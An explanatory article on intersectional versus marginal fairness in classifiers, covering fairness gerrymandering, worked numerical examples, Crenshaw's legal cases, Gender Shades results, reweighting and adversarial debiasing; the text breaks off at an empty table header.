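# Why fairness algorithms that equalise outcomes by race and by sex can still be unfair where the two cross

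## What are marginal and intersectional fairness, and how are they measured?

Algorithmic fairness research, a branch of machine learning, studies automated decisions that treat some groups of people worse than others. Researchers usually pick a personal characteristic, such as sex or race, and compare a statistic, such as the approval rate, between groups. Marginal fairness means that the statistic is approximately equal between groups when each characteristic is considered alone, so women are compared with men, and Black people with white people. Intersectional fairness means that the statistic is approximately equal across every combination of characteristics, such as Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

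The systems in question are mostly classifiers. A classifier is a program that takes data about a person and assigns that person to one of two classes, for instance "will repay the loan" or "will default". It learns to do this from past cases, each of which carries a label, the true outcome as the records have it. Usually one class is better for the person to land in, and assigning someone to it is the favourable decision. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, take credit scoring as their example, where a good rating is favourable and a bad one unfavourable. (The convention can be odd. In one of their five datasets, on customers who may miss payments, the "favourable" label is default.)

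A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex, race, age, religion or disability, for which unequal treatment is a concern. A marginal group is everyone who shares one value of one protected attribute, such as all women. An intersectional subgroup, or cell, is everyone who shares a combination of values of two or more protected attributes, such as all Black women.

### The fairness criteria

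Write Y for the label, Ŷ for the classifier's decision and A for the protected attribute, with 1 as the favourable value of Y and Ŷ. Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions. For any two groups a and b:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The standard criticism of this formula is that it leaves out the label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a lender could satisfy it by approving the qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, provided the percentages matched. The formula can also rule out a perfect predictor. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group a would repay, and 30 of 100 in group b. A lender who foresaw every outcome would approve exactly those applicants and fail the test, because the two approval rates would differ by 30 percentage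 points.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds instead, which compares only people with the same label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1, this equalises the true positive rate, which is the approval rate among people who would repay. With y = 0, it equalises the false positive rate, which is the approval rate among people who would default. The all-seeing lender meets both conditions, since its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in both groups. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that requires only the y = 1 condition.

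*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), a paper central to this subject, uses "equal opportunity" to mean equal *false* positive rates. If 1 stands for the harmful prediction, such as "will reoffend", equal false positive rates protect the people who deserved the good outcome, which was also Hardt and colleagues' aim. From here on, "equal opportunity" means equal true positive rates.

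*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) shows that where base rates differ between groups, statistical parity (equal approval rates) and equalised odds (equal true and false positive rates) hold together only in trivial cases. In lending, a group's approval rate is its true positive rate times the share who would repay, plus its false positive rate times the share who would not. If those shares differ between groups but the true and false positive rates do not, approval rates can match only when the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, and the decision then carries no information about who repays. The paper also warns that the labels themselves may be unreliable. If the records show arrests, and police patrol one group more heavily, an error rate computed from those records is a poor guide to who committed a crime.

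That problem affects which criterion suits intersectional questions. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues favour parity. They argue that criteria which allow for group differences in "merit" or "risk" assume a roughly level playing field, whereas intersectional theory holds that unfair social processes helped to produce those differences. If people's underlying potential is much the same in every group, equal outcomes are the sensible target. Someone who thinks the labels are sound has less reason to accept this argument and will prefer equalised odds. Either criterion can be applied to cells as well as marginal groups by letting A stand for a combination of attributes.

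### Which groups to compare

Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, distinguish three families of groups. For k attributes with two values each, the counts are:

| Family | With race and sex | Number of groups | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal groups | women, men, white people, people of colour | 2k | 4 | 8 |
| Cells | white men, men of colour, white women, women of colour | 2^k | 4 | 16 |
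| All groups that fix at least one attribute | all eight of the above | 3^k − 1 | 8 | 80 |

In the last formula, each attribute has three options: its first value, its second value, or unspecified. Subtracting 1 removes the case where every attribute is unspecified, which is the whole population.

With two attributes, the third family contains only the marginal groups and the cells, but with four it also contains groups in between. The hate-speech data that Subramanian and colleagues used record gender, age, race and location, each with two values. The resulting 80 groups consist of 8 marginal groups, 24 that fix two attributes, 32 that fix three, and 16 cells. One of the 24 is older women of any race and location, who are neither a marginal group nor a cell. The numbers grow faster when attributes have more values. For example, five racial categories and two sexes make 7 marginal groups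 and 10 cells. Buyl and De Bie object that this growth reduces the statistical power that made group comparisons attractive, and that many people do not fit neatly into such categories.

### How to score a violation

Real classifiers never produce exactly equal rates, so an auditor needs to measure how unequal they are. Chen and colleagues illustrate their measure with approval rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% in four cells. The table below adds invented population shares because one of the scores depends on them.

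| Cell | Share of applicants | Approval rate | Deviation from overall rate (38%) | Share × deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 40% | 50% | +12 points | 0.048 |
| Non-white men | 10% | 40% | +2 points | 0.002 |
| White women | 40% | 30% | −8 points | 0.032 |
| Non-white women | 10% | 20% | −18 points | 0.018 |

The simplest score is the largest gap between any two cells, which here is 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points. For comparison, the gap between men and women is 20 points (48% against 28%), and the gap between white and non-white applicants is 10 points (40% against 30%).

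A second score is the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest, here 20/50 = 0.4. An earlier legal version of this idea is the "80% rule" in US federal guidelines, under which a ratio below 0.8 between a disadvantaged and an advantaged group is evidence of adverse impact. Foulds and colleagues extend the comparison to every pair of cells and every outcome, including refusals. Their measure, differential fairness, is the smallest ε for which all the ratios lie between e^−ε and e^ε. In the table the worst ratio is 50/20 = 2.5, so ε is about 0.92, whereas perfect equality would give 0.

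The gap and the ratio can suggest very different levels of unfairness when approvals are rare. If all four approval rates were divided by ten, the largest gap would shrink to 3 points, but the ratio would stay at 0.4. Whether a 3-point gap is small depends on the decision. For a scarce job, an applicant from the worst-off cell would still have less than half the chance of one from the best-off cell.

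Kearns and colleagues use a size-weighted gap. For a group g, it is the group's share of the population times the distance between its rate and the overall rate:

P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g)|

A classifier passes at level γ if no group in the chosen family scores above γ. The false-positive version computes the rates among people whose label is 0, and its weight is the share of the population who are in the group and have that label. The last column of the table gives the values, which rank the cells differently from the other scores. White men, the best-treated cell, have the largest value, 0.048. Non-white women have by far the lowest approval rate but score 0.018, compared with 0.032 for white women, because there are four times as many white women.

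Foulds and colleagues object to this weighting because it discounts the small and marginalised groups that intersectional analysis exists to protect. A group's score equals s(1 − s) times the gap between it and everyone else, where s is its share of the population. A classifier could therefore refuse every member of a group that makes up 2% of the population, approve everyone else, and score under 0.02. On COMPAS, a dataset about a system for predicting reoffending, Foulds and colleagues found that only large groups received high values on the weighted measure. Kearns and colleagues have a statistical reason for the weight, since a rate computed from a handful of people is mostly noise. But that noise only makes the size of a small group's gap uncertain, whereas a low score implies that the unfairness is minor.

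Anyone using the size-weighted score also has to check the marginal groups, not only the cells. Without weighting, the gap between men and women cannot exceed the largest gap between cells, because a marginal group's rate is an average of the rates in its cells. Foulds and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their ratio measure. Size-weighted gaps, however, can add up. White women's 0.032 and non-white women's 0.018 make 0.050 for women as a whole, which is more than the weighted gap for any single cell.

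### Where the concern came from

The problem predates fairness algorithms. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described it in an article on American discrimination law, *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). One of the cases she discussed was a suit that five Black women brought against General Motors over layoffs at its St. Louis plant. The facts appear in the Eighth Circuit's ruling on appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970, the plant employed only one Black woman, a janitor. It employed other women in the room that made seats and upholstery, but none of them were Black. It hired 137 Black women in 1973, but a recession led it to lay off workers in January 1974, starting with the most recent hires. About a quarter of the workforce lost their jobs, including every Black woman in production.

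In 1976 the trial court had refused to hear the case as one about Black women. It would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". On sex, it reasoned that General Motors had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the seniority system had no past sex discrimination to perpetuate. It wanted the race claim to join another suit against the company. Crenshaw pointed out that the women hired before the Act were white. The court had in effect let white women's experience define sex discrimination and Black men's define race discrimination, so Black women had protection only where their treatment matched that of one of those groups. She called this a "single-axis framework".

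The Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claims under the Act, but on other grounds, and did not fully share the trial court's reasoning. Crenshaw also notes that some courts did accept claims that Black women brought specifically as Black women. A second case she discusses, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, is closer to the measurement problem. The court would not let a Black woman represent all female employees, so she could use only the statistics on Black women. The numbers were so small that promoting two Black women would have brought the group up to its expected share of supervisors.

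Crenshaw argued that the experience of Black women is more than the sum of racism and sexism, and that adding Black women to an existing framework would not fix the framework. Machine learning researchers adopted a narrower part of her claim, which can be measured by comparing rates between groups.

The best-known early count came from Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*. They tested three commercial services that label a photographed face male or female, using portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist classified the skin types. The error rates, in percent, were as follows:

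| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| All men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| All lighter-skinned people | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

IBM's error rates differ by 14.7 percentage points between the sexes and 19.2 between skin types, but by 34.4 between the best and worst combinations of sex and skin type. Face++ made almost no errors on darker-skinned men, so nearly all its errors on darker faces were on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru also analysed the South African portraits alone, because poorer photographs from some parliaments might have explained part of the pattern. The South African portraits were of good and consistent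 quality, and darker-skinned women again had the highest error rates, between 23.8% and 36.0%.

These figures describe the products as they stood in April and May 2017. They also depend on the use of a deliberately balanced set of faces, in which darker-skinned women made up 21.3%, compared with 4.4% in IJB-A, a US government benchmark. If IBM's service had made errors at the same rate for each group on a set with IJB-A's proportions, its overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12%, and the size-weighted gap for darker-skinned women would have fallen from 0.048 to 0.013.

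A check by sex alone or by skin type alone would still have flagged all three services, but it would have understated the problem. The toy classifier that Kearns and colleagues describe would pass such single-attribute checks, because its approval rates are equal by race and by sex, yet they are as unequal as possible across the subgroups that combine the two.

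## Why can a classifier be fair on every attribute and unfair where they cross?

A marginal group's rate is a weighted average of the rates in its cells. If w is the share of women who are white, and everyone is either Black or white, then:

approval rate of women = w × (rate of white women) + (1 − w) × (rate of Black women)

If women are split into two racial groups of the same size, a rate of 50% for women overall could mean 50% in each group, or 100% in one and 0% in the other.

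The toy classifier of Kearns and colleagues has this all-or-nothing pattern on both attributes. In their imaginary population, race and sex are independent and evenly split, so each of the four combinations of race and sex makes up a quarter of the people. The classifier approves all Black men and all white women, and nobody else.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
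| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both single-attribute checks find 50% against 50%, while the cells differ by 100 points.

The same problem can arise when we compare error rates instead of approval rates. Suppose half the people in every cell would repay a loan. Within each cell, the classifier's decisions don't depend on whether an applicant would repay, so the true positive rate and false positive rate both equal the approval rate shown in the table. The classifier therefore satisfies equalised odds by race and by sex, even though it rejects every Black woman who would have repaid.

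Kearns and colleagues use the term "fairness gerrymandering" for cases where a classifier appears fair to each group defined by a single attribute but is unfair to subgroups within those groups. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) explains that the name comes from the practice of drawing electoral districts to secure a chosen result, but fairness gerrymandering can happen without anyone intending it.

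### How much the marginal checks leave open

With k attributes of two values each, a classifier has 2^k cell rates, one for each combination of values. Marginal parity imposes one equation per attribute, such as requiring the men's rate to equal the women's, so the cell rates can still vary in 2^k − k independent ways. One is to raise or lower them all together, which changes how generous the lender is without creating any disparity. The other 2^k − k − 1 are independent patterns of disparity that no marginal check can detect.

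| Attributes | Cell rates | Parity equations | Undetectable patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 26 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 1,013 |

With two attributes, the only such pattern is the one in the toy classifier, where two diagonally opposite cells gain and the other two lose. Three attributes allow one pattern for each pair of attributes and one more that involves all three. An auditor who checks every pair can still miss the three-way pattern. For example, suppose race, sex and age form eight equal cells, and a classifier approves anyone with exactly zero or two of the traits "Black", "female" and "over 40". The approval rate is 50% for Black women as a whole, and for every other group defined by one or two of the attributes. But the classifier approves every Black woman aged 40 or under and none over 40.

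When attributes have more values, rates can differ between the crossed groups in more ways while parity holds on each attribute. Five racial categories and two sexes make ten groups, and parity by race and by sex imposes five equations on their rates. That leaves one degree of freedom for the overall rate and four for differences between the groups. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics* notes that researchers have paid considerably less attention to settings with many groups.

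All this freedom would matter less if classifiers had no reason to use it, but a program that maximises accuracy subject to marginal parity does have one. Suppose three independent attributes each have an advantaged value, which half the population holds, and people with more advantages are more likely to repay. A lender wants approval rates as close as possible to repayment rates, on average, while approving half of all applicants and equalising approvals on each attribute. The best solution is strange:

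| Advantaged values | Number of cells | Would repay | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 86.4% | 46.4% |
| Two | 3 | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| One | 3 | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| None | 1 | 25.6% | 65.6% |

The lender moves the two extreme cells by 40 points each and leaves the other six alone, for an average change of 10 points per cell. Setting all eight cells to 50% would take an average change of 14.8 points. Marginal parity requires a smaller average change because it allows a 27-point gap between people with no advantages and people with one.

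### Cancellation, dilution and compounding

Checking race and sex separately can miss a gap between groups defined by both in several ways. The differences between these ways matter when estimating how common hidden gaps are.

In cancellation, the classifier makes up for its harsh treatment of one cell by favouring the neighbouring cells. The toy classifier is the extreme case. Suppose a lender with 1,000 applicants starts by approving 40% of every cell, then withdraws 30 approvals from non-white women. It must approve 30 more white women to keep the total for women unchanged, and 30 more non-white men to keep the total for non-white people unchanged. Men and white people now each have 30 approvals too many, so the lender must withdraw 30 from white men. Every cell gains or loses the same number of approvals, so when the cells differ in size, the approval rate changes most in the small ones.

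| Cell | Applicants | Approvals before | Approvals after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 160 | 130 | 32.5% |
| Non-white men | 100 | 40 | 70 | 70% |
| White women | 400 | 160 | 190 | 47.5% |
| Non-white women | 100 | 40 | 10 | 10% |

Every marginal rate is still exactly 40%. The size-weighted score is 0.03 in all four cells, so it cannot distinguish the cell at 10% from the cell at 47.5%.

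If a classifier exactly equalises outcomes by race and by sex, but non-white women fall below the overall average, then non-white men and white women must be above it and white men must be below it. Ordinary prejudice against women and against non-white people is unlikely to favour non-white men over white men. Exact cancellation therefore seems more likely after someone has adjusted a classifier to pass separate tests for race and sex than before.

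A small cell's low approval rate can be diluted in a larger group's average even if no other cell is favoured to offset it. Suppose non-white women are 10% of women, and a lender approves 20% of them and 50% of everybody else. Their 30-point shortfall lowers the rate for women by only 0.1 × 30 = 3 points, to 47%, against 50% for men, and few auditors would object to that gap. But non-white women also count towards the non-white group. If they make up half of it, its rate is 35%, and the 15-point gap by race is easy to notice.

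So dilution hides a cell only if the cell is a small part of every marginal group that contains it. With two attributes, this happens only in unusual populations, such as the General Motors plant in Crenshaw's example, which employed a single Black woman before 1970, but it becomes normal with more attributes. With five independent, evenly split attributes, each cell is a sixteenth of each of its marginal groups, so a 30-point shortfall in one cell lowers each group's rate by less than 2 points. With ten, each cell is 1/512 of each group, and even a fall from 100% to 0% in one cell would lower the marginal rates by only 0.2 points.

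For true positive rates, each cell is weighted by its share of the people who would repay, so a cell with few recorded repayers counts for even less. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) warns that closing every marginal gap in true positive rates does not limit the gap between cells, because a model can match the rates on each attribute while serving a small intersection badly. The paper therefore describes its own test with several attributes as an assessment of marginal fairness only.

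When disadvantages compound, checking each attribute separately does reveal a disparity, but each disparity looks tolerable. Suppose the best-treated subgroup has a 90% approval rate and each disadvantage multiplies a person's chances by 0.8. The approval rate falls to 72% with one disadvantage, 57.6% with two and 46.1% with three. If the attributes are independent, the disadvantaged group on each attribute is approved at exactly 0.8 times the rate of the other group, which just passes the common 80% threshold. Yet the worst-treated subgroup is approved at only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51 times the rate of the best-treated one. With five such attributes, the ratio would be 0.33.

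Gaps measured in percentage points can add together instead, as the 20-point gap by sex and the 10-point gap by race did in the earlier example from Chen and colleagues. Compounding is also the easiest of the three to believe, since it requires only that several disadvantages act in the same direction.

Real cases can mix these mechanisms. Kobayashi and Nakao (2020), in *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias*, give a made-up loan example in which no non-white woman gets a loan:

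| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 0% | 100% | 66.7% |
| White | 86.7% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Both races | 72.2% | 83.3% | |

The ratio by sex is 72.2/83.3 = 0.87 and the ratio by race is 66.7/82.2 = 0.81, so both pass the 0.8 threshold. The percentages are consistent with a group of 3 non-white women, 6 non-white men, 15 white women and 30 white men.

We can use these counts to separate the causes. Suppose the lender had approved 80% of everyone other than the non-white women. The approval rate would have been 66.7% for women and 80% for men, a ratio of 0.83, which still passes the check by sex. Dilution alone would hide the problem there, because non-white women are only a sixth of the women. But they are a third of the non-white applicants, so the ratio by race would have been 0.67, which fails. The lender passes the check by race only through cancellation, because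 it approves every non-white man.

### What equal cells guarantee

Equal cell rates imply equal marginal rates, but the reverse is not true. If every cell has the same approval rate c, then a marginal group made up of whole cells with shares w₁, w₂ and so on has the rate w₁c + w₂c + … = c, because the shares add up to 1. The same argument works for true and false positive rates, with the shares taken among people who have the relevant label.

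Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, state this in terms of statistical independence. A prediction that is independent of all the protected attributes jointly is also independent of each attribute and every smaller combination, but independence from each attribute separately does not guarantee joint independence. Their formulation also covers continuous attributes, such as age, and numerical predictions, such as insurance prices.

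A result that allows some tolerance is more useful in practice, and Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020) prove one in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* that also covers decisions with more than two possible outcomes. They describe each group by its confusion matrix, a table of how often each true label occurs with each decision. A marginal group's confusion matrix is a weighted average of its cells' matrices. Their theorem requires the measure of unfairness to be quasi-convex, meaning that its value for an average of matrices is never higher than its highest value among those matrices. When this holds and every cell is within the tolerance, so is every larger group made up of cells. The linear measures they use for statistical parity and equal opportunity are quasi-convex.

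The size-weighted score depends on a group's size as well as its confusion matrix, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and the weighted gaps of small groups can add up to a larger one in the group that combines them. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four cells of ten people and approval rates of 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%. Each cell is 40 points from the overall rate and holds a quarter of the people, so it scores 0.1. One of the attributes separates the two favoured cells from the other two. Its groups are also 40 points from the overall rate, but each holds half the people, so each scores 0.2.

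Kim and colleagues contrast the 0.1 with an unweighted marginal disparity of 0.4, which makes the discrepancy look larger than it is. With the weight included, the marginal score is 0.2, double the cell score. But the discrepancy grows with the number of attributes. With k binary attributes, a marginal group contains 2^(k−1) cells, so with five attributes its score can be 16 times the highest cell score. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, encounter the same problem with programs that sort people into clusters. They address it by scoring the marginal groups as well as the cells and taking the larger result.

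Fairness within cells also doesn't guarantee fairness by race or by sex if an auditor leaves out small cells, because the averages for each race and sex still include them. Kim and colleagues want to ignore cells that are too small to measure, so their training method separately requires fairness for each race and each sex. When they removed those requirements in an experiment, fairness on a single attribute could get worse even while the subgroup measure looked satisfactory.

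### When marginal gaps predict the gap between cells

Auditors usually have plenty of data on groups defined by one attribute and little on the cells where attributes cross, so they would prefer a theorem that lets them work out fairness across cells from fairness on each attribute. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) show that one exists if the protected attributes are independent of each other, both in the population and among people who received the same decision. Their measure of unfairness is in effect the ε of Foulds and colleagues, the logarithm of the worst ratio between cells.

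The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. For a cell a = (a₁, …, a_d), where d is the number of attributes:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y) × P(A = a | Ŷ = y) / P(A = a)

The two independence conditions turn both P(A = a | Ŷ = y) and P(A = a) into products with one factor per attribute. Applying Bayes' rule again to each factor gives:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y) × ∏ₖ [P(Ŷ = y | Aₖ = aₖ) / P(Ŷ = y)]

Each attribute therefore multiplies the rate by its own factor, which comes from marginal rates. For a given decision, the ratio of the best cell's rate to the worst cell's is the product of the marginal ratios. The figure of 0.51 comes from this multiplicative model.

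Molina and Loiseau call these independence requirements "too strong conditions to actually expect". Many attributes are not independent. Older people, for example, are more likely to be disabled. It is harder to judge by intuition whether attributes are independent among people who received the same decision, but this condition rules out cancellation. Molina and Loiseau show this with a milder version of the toy classifier, in which two opposite cells have approval rates of 25% and the other two have 75%. Race and sex, for example, could be independent in this population, and every marginal rate would be 50%, yet the best cells would have three times the approval rate of the worst. Among the people refused, each of the badly treated cells would make up 37.5% instead of 25%, so race and sex would no longer be independent there.

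For a yes-or-no decision, the conditions are stricter still. Let p be the overall approval rate. For a given value of each of two attributes, let d₁ and d₂ be the value's share among the approved minus its share among the refused. If the attributes are independent among the approved and also among the refused, the covariance between the two values in the whole population is p(1 − p)d₁d₂. Independence in the population requires this to be zero, so d₁ or d₂ must be zero, and one of the attributes then has no marginal gap. Applying this to every pair shows that at most one attribute can have a marginal gap, so there cannot be several gaps that compound.

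*Faithfulness of Probability Distributions and Graphs* (2017) gives the general rule, called singleton-transitivity, for variables with two values. The rule can fail when a decision has more than two possible outcomes. In an example from *Separable and transitive graphoids* (2013), two fair coins are independent, and a third variable with four values records how both landed. The coins remain independent once the record is known, although the record depends on both.

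Disparities can still compound in yes-or-no decisions under a weaker version of the theorem, which Molina and Loiseau give in an appendix. This version covers only one outcome, such as approval, and does not require the attributes to be independent among the people refused. The product formula is then exact for approvals but can be wrong for refusals. In the earlier example with three ratios of 0.8, the refusal rate is 10% in the best-treated cell and 53.9% in the worst, a ratio of 5.4. Multiplying the marginal refusal ratios would give only 3.6.

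Molina and Loiseau also prove a bound for populations that violate the conditions. It allows a fraction δ of comparisons between people to exceed the bound, and adds a penalty of 2√2 × s*/√δ on the logarithmic scale, where s* measures how far the attributes are from independence. With δ = 0.1, even a modest s* of 0.1 adds 0.89, which multiplies the permitted ratio by about 2.4.

A test of the approach used 2,458,285 records from the 1990 US census. It trained a random forest, a standard type of classifier, to predict poverty, and examined 12 sets of eight protected attributes, such as sex, being Hispanic and not speaking English at home. The bounds were loose, but the simple estimate, which adds up the marginal gaps, was reasonably close to the true gap on average. This suggests that disadvantages in these data mostly accumulated instead of cancelling. The test covered only sets of attributes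 for which every cell contained people with both decisions, so it does not show how the estimate performs when cells are empty.

The estimate did much worse on artificial populations with ten attributes and randomly generated cell rates. Each marginal rate averaged over 512 cells and was near 50%, so the estimate was close to zero even though the cells differed widely. The same problem arises with a classifier trained to exact marginal parity. Training makes its marginal gaps zero, so their sum is zero however unequal the cells are.

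## What do reweighting, adversarial debiasing and post-processing each equalise?

Deleting sex from the data often fails to stop a classifier from treating people differently by sex, because other inputs carry much of the same information. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained classifiers on census records with and without the sex column and measured the gap in favourable decisions between men and women. Deleting the column cut the gap from 34.9 to 17.9 percentage points on Dutch records, but the gap barely changed on American records, going from 16.5 to 16.7.

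Most fairness algorithms therefore use the protected attribute instead of hiding it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, sort them by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing methods, such as reweighting, change the training data. In-processing methods, such as adversarial debiasing, change how the model is trained. Post-processing methods change a finished model's decisions, for example by adjusting them by group.

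The same small dataset can show what each method does. It is artificial, and its disparities cancel exactly. It has 400 past loan applicants, and the lender knows only their race and sex.

| Cell | Applicants | Favourable labels | Unfavourable labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| White women | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| White men | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The 400 people include 200 men, 200 women, 200 Black people and 200 white people, and half of each group has the favourable label. Neither race nor sex alone helps predict the label, but the two together do. The most accurate classifier approves all Black men, all white women and nobody else, like the toy classifier of Kearns and colleagues, and it classifies 320 of the 400 people correctly.

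As before, it passes every marginal test. In each marginal group its true positive rate is now 80% and its false positive rate 20%.

A model that only adds an effect of race to an effect of sex cannot represent this pattern and would give all 400 people the same score. The examples below assume a model that can learn interactions between the two attributes, such as a neural network.

### Reweighting

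Kamiran and Calders wanted to remove the link between a protected attribute and the label without altering any labels. Their method, which they call reweighing, gives each training example a weight that depends on its group a and its label y:

weight(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

Reweighting gives each example a weight equal to the share of the data that would have its group and label if the two were independent, divided by the share that actually has them. Examples whose combination of group and label is rarer than it would be under independence get a weight above 1, and those whose combination is more common get a weight below 1.

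Their example has ten job applicants. Four of the five men were hired and two of the five women. Women are half the applicants and 60% of all applicants were hired, so if hiring were independent of sex, hired women would make up 30% of the data. They actually make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Each refused woman gets 0.67, each hired man 0.75 and the one refused man 2. With these weights, the women count as three hired and two refused, and so do the men, so both hiring rates are 60%. A classifier then trains on the weighted data, where a mistake on the refused man counts as much as mistakes on three refused women.

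On the 80/20 dataset, weighting by sex changes nothing. Women are half the data and half the labels are favourable, so if sex and label were independent, women with favourable labels would make up a quarter of the data. They do make up a quarter (100 out of 400), so their weight is 0.25/0.25 = 1. The other three combinations of sex and label also have a weight of 1, as do all the combinations of race and label. Multiplying the two sets of weights together wouldn't help, since every product is also 1. The training data is therefore unchanged, and the learner finds the same classifier as it would without reweighting.

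The formula gives a different answer when A is the cell:

| Examples | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Number, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men or white women, favourable (each cell) | 12.5% | 20% | 0.625 | 80 → 50 |
| Black men or white women, unfavourable (each cell) | 12.5% | 5% | 2.5 | 20 → 50 |
| Black women or white men, favourable (each cell) | 12.5% | 5% | 2.5 | 20 → 50 |
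| Black women or white men, unfavourable (each cell) | 12.5% | 20% | 0.625 | 80 → 50 |

Every cell now has a favourable rate of 50%, so race and sex together no longer predict the label. A classifier that uses only race and sex can do no better than chance on the weighted data, and any rule that treats the four cells alike gets only half of the original labels right, down from 80%. How bad that is depends on the labels. Kamiran and Calders give the example of an employment bureau whose records show which applicants companies chose to hire. If the companies were prejudiced, some of the lost accuracy came from matching their prejudiced decisions.

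Their paper is limited to one attribute with two values. For an attribute with more values, they suggest keeping the disadvantaged group and merging everyone else into one comparison group. If we treat the cell as the attribute and Black women as the disadvantaged group, Black women and the merged group both end up with a weighted rate of 50%. But the merged group includes white men, who started at the same 20% as Black women. Reweighting gives the merged group's favourable examples a weight of 0.83 and its unfavourable ones 1.25, which lowers the rate for white men to 14% and the rate for Black men and white women from 80% to 73%.

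The same paper has a more intrusive method, called massaging, which changes some negative labels to positive in the disadvantaged group and the same number of positive labels to negative in the other. It chooses the people nearest the borderline. The number of swaps is the gap between the groups' rates of positive labels, times the size of one group, times the size of the other, divided by the total number of people. For the ten job applicants, this is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1 swap. For the 80/20 dataset, massaging makes no swaps by race or by sex, because both gaps are zero.

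Even with the right groups, reweighting equalises the rate of positive labels in the training data, not the rate of positive decisions. Kamiran and Calders say only that fairer predictions are "likely" to follow. Other inputs, such as income, may still predict the weighted label and differ between groups, in which case approval rates will differ too. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found that reweighting often left substantial disparities.

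### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing works on the predictions directly. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train two models side by side. The predictor estimates the label from a person's data, and the adversary estimates the protected attribute from the predictor's output. If the adversary does better with that output than it would without it, the output must be related to the attribute.

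Each model has a loss, a number that measures how wrong it is. The predictor's is L_P, which compares its output with the true label. The adversary's is L_A, which compares its guess with the person's true group. The adversary trains in the ordinary way, by adjusting its own weights to lower L_A. The predictor adjusts its weights in the direction opposite to this expression:

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

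The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the predictor's weights, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Moving against ∇L_P is ordinary training. The middle term, proj(∇L_P), is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A. Subtracting it removes any step that would improve the predictions in a way that also lowers the adversary's loss. The last term moves the predictor to raise the adversary's loss, and α sets how strongly.

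Suppose a predictor has two weights, ∇L_P is (3, 4) and ∇L_A is (1, 0). Ordinary training would lower both weights, but lowering the first would also lower the adversary's loss. The projection is (3, 0), so the full expression is (−α, 4). The update therefore lowers the second weight and raises the first by an amount that depends on α.

The fairness criterion depends on what the adversary receives. For statistical parity, it receives only the predictor's output. For equalised odds, it also receives the true label, so training penalises the predictor only for information about the group that the label doesn't already provide. For equal opportunity, it receives the output only for people with favourable labels. In each case the output is a score, such as a probability, because gradients cannot pass through a yes-or-no decision.

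Zhang and colleagues prove that a strong enough adversary would enforce these criteria if the training converged. The proof uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and an even choice among four options has two. The best possible adversary's average loss equals the uncertainty about the group that remains once the output is known. If that equals the uncertainty before the output was known, the output contains no information about the group, which is statistical parity.

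We can calculate these quantities for the toy classifier:

| What the adversary guesses | Uncertainty without the decision | Uncertainty with the decision | Correct guesses without | Correct guesses with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
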